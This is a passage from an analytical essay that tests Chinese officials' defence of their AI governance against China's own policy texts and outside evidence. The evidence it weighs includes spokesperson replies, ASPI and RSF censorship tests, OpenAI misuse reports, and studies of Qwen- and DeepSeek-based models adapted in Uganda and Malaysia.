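Liu Pengyu, the embassy's spokesperson, said China was "rapidly building an AI governance system with distinct national characteristics" that balanced development and security, but he did not address the memo. His reply is consistent with the sovereignty argument because he did not deny that China shapes its models' output, and he implied that it was entitled to govern them in its own way.

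The argument is weaker for the English-language half of the test. A right to regulate Chinese territory does not by itself justify giving a reader in Manila Beijing's view of who owns the islands. The Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion. China could reply that every model reflects the society that built it, or that training data can slant a model's answers without any official instruction. Liu made neither argument, and he did not point out that the memo came from a rival government with an interest in the result.

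In October the embassy took a harder line. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. Lyngaas and Sciutto of CNN reported in *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals* that one user wanted help with a proposal for a tool to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other "high-risk" people. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political and religious content. OpenAI banned both users. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) had described a similar case involving sales pitches for social media monitoring tools.

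Liu told CNN that China opposed "groundless attacks and slanders". He then repeated the July phrase about "distinct national characteristics" and listed the government's ethical guidelines and its laws and regulations on algorithms, generative AI and data security.

Liu's word "groundless" suggests that OpenAI had no evidence, but he did not say which finding was wrong. He could have pointed out that OpenAI called the first user only "likely connected" to a government entity, and that a request for help with a proposal does not prove that anyone built the tool. His list of rules is a weaker answer than it looks, because the generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public and would not apply to a system built solely for the police. Liu did not say whether any of the other rules would restrain such a system.

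In December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank funded partly by the Australian and other governments, published *The party's AI* (2025), which accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. CNN asked China's State Council Information Office and its justice ministry for comment, but neither had replied when Yeung's article *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* appeared. Both had previously criticised ASPI for taking American government money and said it had "no credibility". ASPI's funding is a fair reason to check its evidence carefully, but it does not refute the procurement documents and model tests the report cites.

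The Foreign Ministry's silence about the report that week means little, because the published transcripts of Lin Jian's briefings from 1 December, the day it came out, to 4 December contain no question about it. On 1 December Reuters did ask about arrests in Hong Kong over a petition for government accountability after a fire. Lin said this was "not related to foreign affairs" and referred the reporter to the Hong Kong government. The ministry can thus promote people-centred AI abroad while declining questions about political speech at home as outside its remit.

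Lin spent much of the same week complaining that Japan would not state its full position on Taiwan. On 4 December he said "no change to the position" was a "far from adequate" response. By that standard, Guo's and Liu's repeated statements of principle are also inadequate.

Chinese officials sometimes respond to commercial disputes with substantive arguments. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In April Guo called the American claims about AI intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). But in July, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which is a claim Americans can check.

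The change did not last, or at least did not spread to the Foreign Ministry. American security agencies later named six Chinese companies and the American models that each had allegedly targeted. Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, answered that China's AI came from self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that she did not address any of the allegations against individual companies.

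### Is a ban on DeepSeek a sovereign choice?

Under China's principle of digital sovereignty, every country may choose its own AI products. A country that keeps DeepSeek off its officials' computers seems to be doing that. China announced the principle more than a year after these replies, but it had already told suppliers in the Initiative to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. If China's content rules are a national choice that outsiders should respect, South Korea's decision about its civil servants' devices seems to be one too.

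Officials can answer that they accept lawful regulation and object only to restrictions that use security as a pretext. That distinction makes sense because a government can have the authority to make a decision and still make it in bad faith. Trade partners often accuse one another of disguising protectionism as safety. Guo made both points in a reply on 17 February, saying that companies must obey local law and that governments should not politicise technology.

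Guo did not explain how to tell legitimate restrictions from illegitimate ones. The South Korean suspension is a good test because the regulator relied on a privacy law, did not restrict existing users and offered DeepSeek a way to have the suspension lifted, and the company itself admitted a shortcoming. If any restriction counts as lawful regulation, this one should. Guo did not say that it did, and he answered the question about it with the same warning he had used for the bans on government devices. He also didn't call the suspension illegitimate, so the warning may have been a general reminder. But a reminder that follows every restriction, whatever its basis, does not help anyone judge which ones are legitimate.

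In July 2026, the commerce ministry came closer to giving a criterion for legitimate restrictions. It said that American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation "lack factual and legal grounds", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). As a general rule, this would make a restriction legitimate if it rests on evidence and law. South Korea's suspension would probably meet that standard. The bans on government devices are harder to judge, since a cautious government may want to avoid a risk before it is proven.

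Officials could also distinguish between a country refusing a product itself and pressing others to refuse it. The position paper of July 2026 supports this reading, because it objects to countries being "forced to take sides". China could then condemn American pressure on third countries without objecting to Seoul's choice for itself. This seems the most coherent version of the official view, but the Foreign Ministry would have to stop complaining that the concept of security is being overstretched when it is asked about purely national bans.

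Officials could instead say that each country has the sovereign right to decide its own policy and that others have the right to criticise it. That would remove the contradiction, since China could call a ban politicised while accepting that the other country was entitled to impose it. But foreigners could then criticise Chinese censorship on the same terms. A South Korean minister's comments on Chinese chatbots, for example, would be no more interference than Guo's comments on South Korean policy. This position would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's 2023 paper, which warned against interference in the name of online human rights.

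| Criticism | Official reply | What remained unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek is unsafe for official use (February 2025) | China protects data by law and never asks for illegal collection; others overstretch national security | What data Chinese law lets the authorities demand |
| DeepSeek sent South Korean users' data abroad without consent (April 2025) | Guo was "not familiar" with the case and repeated the standard reply | Whether the transfers happened |
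| Authoritarian governments use AI to control citizens (February 2025) | China supports safe, inclusive AI and opposes ideological lines | Whether China uses AI this way |
| Chinese models favour Beijing's positions (July 2025) | China's governance has "distinct national characteristics" | Why foreign users should get the same slant |
| Users linked to the Chinese government sought help with surveillance tools (October 2025) | "Groundless attacks and slanders", followed by a list of rules | Which findings were wrong, and whether the rules bind the police |
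| The party uses AI for censorship and repression (December 2025) | No reply to CNN by publication; earlier attacks on ASPI's credibility | The report's evidence |

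## Does the defence hold against China's own texts and the evidence?

Officials left most of the critics' evidence unanswered, but China's own documents contain better replies than its spokespeople gave. One reply concerns China's promise to oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion. This promise looks the most damaging to the defence because the government seems to break it by telling chatbots how to discuss China's political system.

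### Does opinion control at home break the Initiative?

In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China opposes "using AI technologies for the purposes of manipulating public opinion" without saying whose opinion it means. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about exports, after a call to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws "when providing them with AI products and services", and in the same sentence China condemns interference in their internal affairs.

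The ministry's Chinese text supports this outward reading more strongly than the English translation does. In the Chinese, China opposes 利用人工智能技术优势操纵舆论, or "exploiting an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion". The translators left out "advantage", which suggests a country strong in AI using its lead against a weaker one. They also left out suppliers' duty to accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they serve (接受他国法律管辖).

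Within a month of the announcement, RAND, an American think tank, applied the clause to China's conduct abroad. *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023) was about protecting the 2024 elections rather than Chinese internet users.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether "public opinion" means only opinion in other countries. "Other countries'" (他国) stands before "internal affairs" and "sovereignty" but not before "public opinion", and a state with advanced AI also has a technological advantage over its own citizens. The narrower meaning still fits the paragraph better, and under it China can control opinion at home without breaching the letter of the Initiative.

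Officials could also call their domestic practice "guidance" (舆论导向), the party's term for steering public opinion, rather than manipulation. That reply is weaker because it depends on who chooses the label. Colville, Yang and colleagues object in *Guided Intelligence*, a study of Chinese AI and propaganda, that the party itself decides what counts as manipulation or false information.

The textual defence works and is consistent with cyber sovereignty, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim to be "people-centred". Someone deceived by a machine suffers the same harm whether the deceiver is a foreign government or their own. If China objects only to deception by foreign governments, the clause protects states from each other and does little for the people being deceived.

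### Privacy and discrimination

Other clauses do not mention foreign customers. China calls for laws to "ensure personal privacy and data security in the R&D and application of AI", and opposes the "illegal" collection and use of personal information. Like Guo's denial about DeepSeek, that opposition exempts whatever the law permits. The aim of ensuring privacy is broader, since a law that authorises surveillance can still fail to protect privacy.

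The non-discrimination clause has no such exception and covers bias by ethnicity or belief at every stage from data collection to the finished product. Its Chinese word for ethnicity, 民族, is also the ordinary term for Uyghurs, Tibetans and China's other recognised ethnic groups. The next clause calls for a timely response to "domestic and international ethical concerns", so officials can't argue that the whole Initiative is about foreign relations.

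The most detailed recent evidence on both clauses comes from ASPI's December 2025 report, which the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for.

Its findings on minority languages are the most relevant to discrimination. In 2023 China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory's researchers gather online posts from ethnic regions and analyse the text, pictures and video for sentiment. They aim to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would spot topics, track them and give early warning. The laboratory says on its website that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity.

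Officials could answer that this is equal treatment. Chinese censorship software already screens posts in Chinese but works poorly in minority languages, so the laboratory would only extend the same screening to Uyghur. That answer is weakened by the laboratory's singling out of these groups as a threat to stability. However, this is a research programme, not a working system, and ASPI itself calls its evidence on minorities "necessarily partial".

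On policing, ASPI examined Shanghai's Pudong district, where a "City Brain" combines data on everything from rubbish collection to emergency calls. Western media reported in 2021 that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district required software to catch illegal parking and to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The document did not specify which gatherings would set off an alarm. Shanghai prosecutors have a system that can recommend sentences, and defence lawyers cannot examine its underlying model.

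A defender of these systems would point to public safety, which is part of the official meaning of "people-centred". According to a police newspaper cited by ASPI, officers in Hangzhou arrested a fugitive within 17 minutes of a camera system recognising him. But Chinese police also used surveillance technology to trace people who had protested against Covid lockdowns in 2022, including some who had covered their faces, and warned them at home not to protest again. ASPI cautions that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what the products can do, and it did not check their claims in detail. The documents are therefore better evidence of what the authorities want than of what every system achieves.

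ASPI also tested for censorship by asking AI models to explain the likely meaning of 200 images, of which 160 showed subjects likely to trigger censorship and 40 were controls. It ran each image three times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese on eight combinations of model and hosting company, for 14,400 responses. Alibaba's Qwen model, accessed through the company's international cloud service, answered fewer than 30% of prompts with sensitive images. It did worst on the Tiananmen massacre, Tibetan independence, the repression of Uyghurs, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

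These refusals are better evidence of political censorship than of ethnic bias. On the same service, Qwen also failed to answer 15% of prompts in a control group of mainly protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, so the filter seems to react to protest in general. A response from Baidu's model, Ernie, bears more directly on belief. Ernie's answer to an English prompt about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London mentioned the group's persecution, but its answer in simplified Chinese included a warning to resist "the infiltration of cults". Officials would reply that Falun Gong is a dangerous cult and not a protected belief, but this again leaves the state to decide what the clause covers.

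The most serious findings on ethnicity predate the Initiative. On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs, based on a review of documentary material whose credibility it had evaluated (OHCHR, 2022). According to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by the human rights organisation ISHR, the office found "severe and undue restrictions" on many rights, with a "discriminatory component" against Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim communities, and concluded that these might amount to crimes against humanity.

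In its official statement, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*, China treated the matter as an internal affair. It said the UN human rights office's assessment violated the principles of dialogue and "non-politicization" and damaged the office's credibility. China presents its policies in Xinjiang as a fight against terrorism and extremism, a goal any government may pursue. But neither the appeal to internal affairs nor the goal of fighting terrorism answers the assessment's finding of discrimination.

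The assessment covers far more than AI and predates the announcement of the AI policy by fourteen months, so it can't prove a breach of that policy. It matters because of the tools involved, which ASPI says include facial-recognition cameras across Xinjiang, compulsory surveillance apps, and "predictive policing" that flags people whose behaviour the authorities consider suspicious. If officials use such tools mainly against one ethnic group, they are doing what every country is meant to avoid under the non-discrimination clause. China wrote that clause itself, so officials can't dismiss the objection by appealing to sovereignty.

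Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, observes that the Action Plan urges the protection of privacy but leaves out freedom of expression and access to information. Yet China also pledges in the Action Plan to fulfil the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024 and which commits governments to respect, protect and promote human rights in the digital space. Through this pledge, China accepted by reference the term "human rights", which it had left out of the Action Plan's own wording.

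Officials can fairly say that the Compact is not a treaty, and that human rights law lets states limit speech to protect national security and public order. But the law also requires such limits to be necessary, and it is hard to see how a ban on harming the country's image could meet that requirement.

### Do China's limits travel with its models?

A state's right to regulate mainly covers its own territory, so the sovereignty argument starts to count against China if Chinese models apply domestic content limits to users in Kampala or New York.

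For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, using accounts set to New York. None of the chatbots would give any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention. When DeepSeek began listing Chinese laureates, the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu" appeared. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". Most of the questions were in Chinese, but those in English, French and Japanese produced almost identical results.

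RSF gives no refusal rates and no comparison with chatbots from other countries. Euronews (2026) reports on a *PNAS Nexus* study in which researchers put more than 100 political questions to Chinese models and to models developed elsewhere. They found that the Chinese models often refused to answer or repeated official positions.

American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that put the same political questions to several American models in Chinese and in English. GPT-4o's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answer in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's was 88% of the time. Liu never replied that training data alone can slant a model, but these results support that reply. It is awkward for Beijing, though, because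 the researchers traced the slant to Chinese state media.

The amount of censorship also depends on which company runs the model. When ASPI used Qwen through an American host, the response rate for sensitive images rose to 98% in English and 80% in simplified Chinese, but only 65% in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Much of the censorship therefore came from Alibaba's own service. The rest was probably in the model itself, and would remain whichever company hosted it.

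Uganda provides a test of how such a model behaves after a foreign developer adapts it. In October 2025 the Ugandan government and a local non-profit, Sunbird AI, launched Sunflower, a model built on Qwen for the country's many languages. Researchers at the China Media Project asked it several questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but others described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi was a dictator. When they asked how Chinese competition affected local firms, the answer was favourable twice and mildly critical the third time.

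Sunflower's output also defended the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament as a reflection of their hard work. Qwen's own answers readily describe that pay as controversial, so this defence can't simply be inherited Chinese censorship. The Ugandan adaptation probably changed the answer. The study is small, but it suggests that local developers can change the political slant of a model's answers without necessarily making them freer.

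Chinese officials' best answer to the charge that China exports censorship is that users can alter the models. Alibaba and DeepSeek release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained models, run them on their own computers and retrain them. Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*, quoting the New York Times, describes thousands of African developers who have turned to Chinese models because they are free to use and modify. In China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa*, the Kenyan researcher Lawrence Nderu calls control the key advantage of open weights over many closed systems. A country that can inspect and retrain a model is more independent than one that relies on a closed American chatbot.

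Retraining is harder than this suggests. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese foundations, and found none completely free of Chinese official guidance. A model from the Japanese company Abeja, built on Qwen, once answered a question about Xinjiang by saying it was inclined to support Beijing's official position. The Malaysian chatbot NurAI, built on DeepSeek, gave a balanced answer when asked about Taiwan's history "as its own country", but gave the Chinese government's position when the researchers typed "it's" instead of "its". A developer who doesn't know Chinese politics well may never think to check for such answers.

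The free-choice argument is also stronger for developers than for their users. Sunbird AI chose Qwen, but a farmer who speaks only Luganda has few other chatbots to choose from. The licences of many Chinese models don't require developers to name the model they built on, so users may not know they are reading a Chinese model's answers.

Most of these examples involve private companies and foreign developers making their own decisions, and none proves that Beijing planned the result. NurAI comes closer to state action. Its maker runs a joint AI centre with an enterprise owned by the Guangxi provincial government, and DeepSeek's staff gave technical help. NurAI repeats Beijing's position on Xinjiang in Malay and Indonesian to a Muslim audience, some of whom have protested in support of the Uyghurs. China can say that it respected Malaysia's sovereignty because the Malaysian side entered the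 arrangement willingly, but it is harder for it to claim that it respected Malaysian users' right to an honest answer.

The studies of adapted models come from a small group of researchers. Alex Colville wrote the Ugandan study and led *Guided Intelligence*, which Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded. He also advised ASPI on its model tests and now works there, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Can European software built on cheap Chinese AI models be trusted?*. Agreement between these reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams. *Guided Intelligence* is also qualitative, so it can show that slanted answers survive retraining but not how often ordinary users see them. Still, ASPI has published its models' responses for others to check, and the *PNAS Nexus* study supports the basic finding of censorship in the original Chinese models.

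### What counts in the defence's favour?

By August 2026 the official case had moved from principles to results. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) described China as turning its principles into "deeper, more concrete action". Some of that action is evidence that China's diplomacy is consistent with its domestic regulation. At home, rules on labelling, children and companion chatbots protect users from deception and dependence, as a people-centred policy should. Abroad, free Chinese models help developers serve languages that the largest companies neglect. Both deliver part of the wellbeing that the slogan promises, but neither restrains the police or gives citizens the right to criticise the government.

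The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in July 2024. Governments of every political kind thereby accepted the aim of helping poorer countries to develop AI, but they weren't deciding whether to endorse Chinese censorship. Similarly, the Assembly's adoption of an American-led resolution on AI by consensus that March didn't mean that it approved of everything American agencies do with the technology.

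Support can also be part of a bargain. Wang quotes the China–Africa action plan for 2025–2027, in which the African side promises "firm support to China on issues relating to its core interests". The plan covers much more than AI, and African governments have their own good reasons to want Chinese investment and training. But a government that has made this promise is not an impartial judge of whether China treats its own citizens the way its diplomats say AI should treat everyone.

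WAICO's 37 signatories show that many governments want what China offers and aren't deterred by its domestic record. That is a considerable diplomatic success and some evidence that the slogans persuade. It is little evidence that China's diplomacy is consistent with its domestic regulation, since no government had to examine how China polices Xinjiang before signing.
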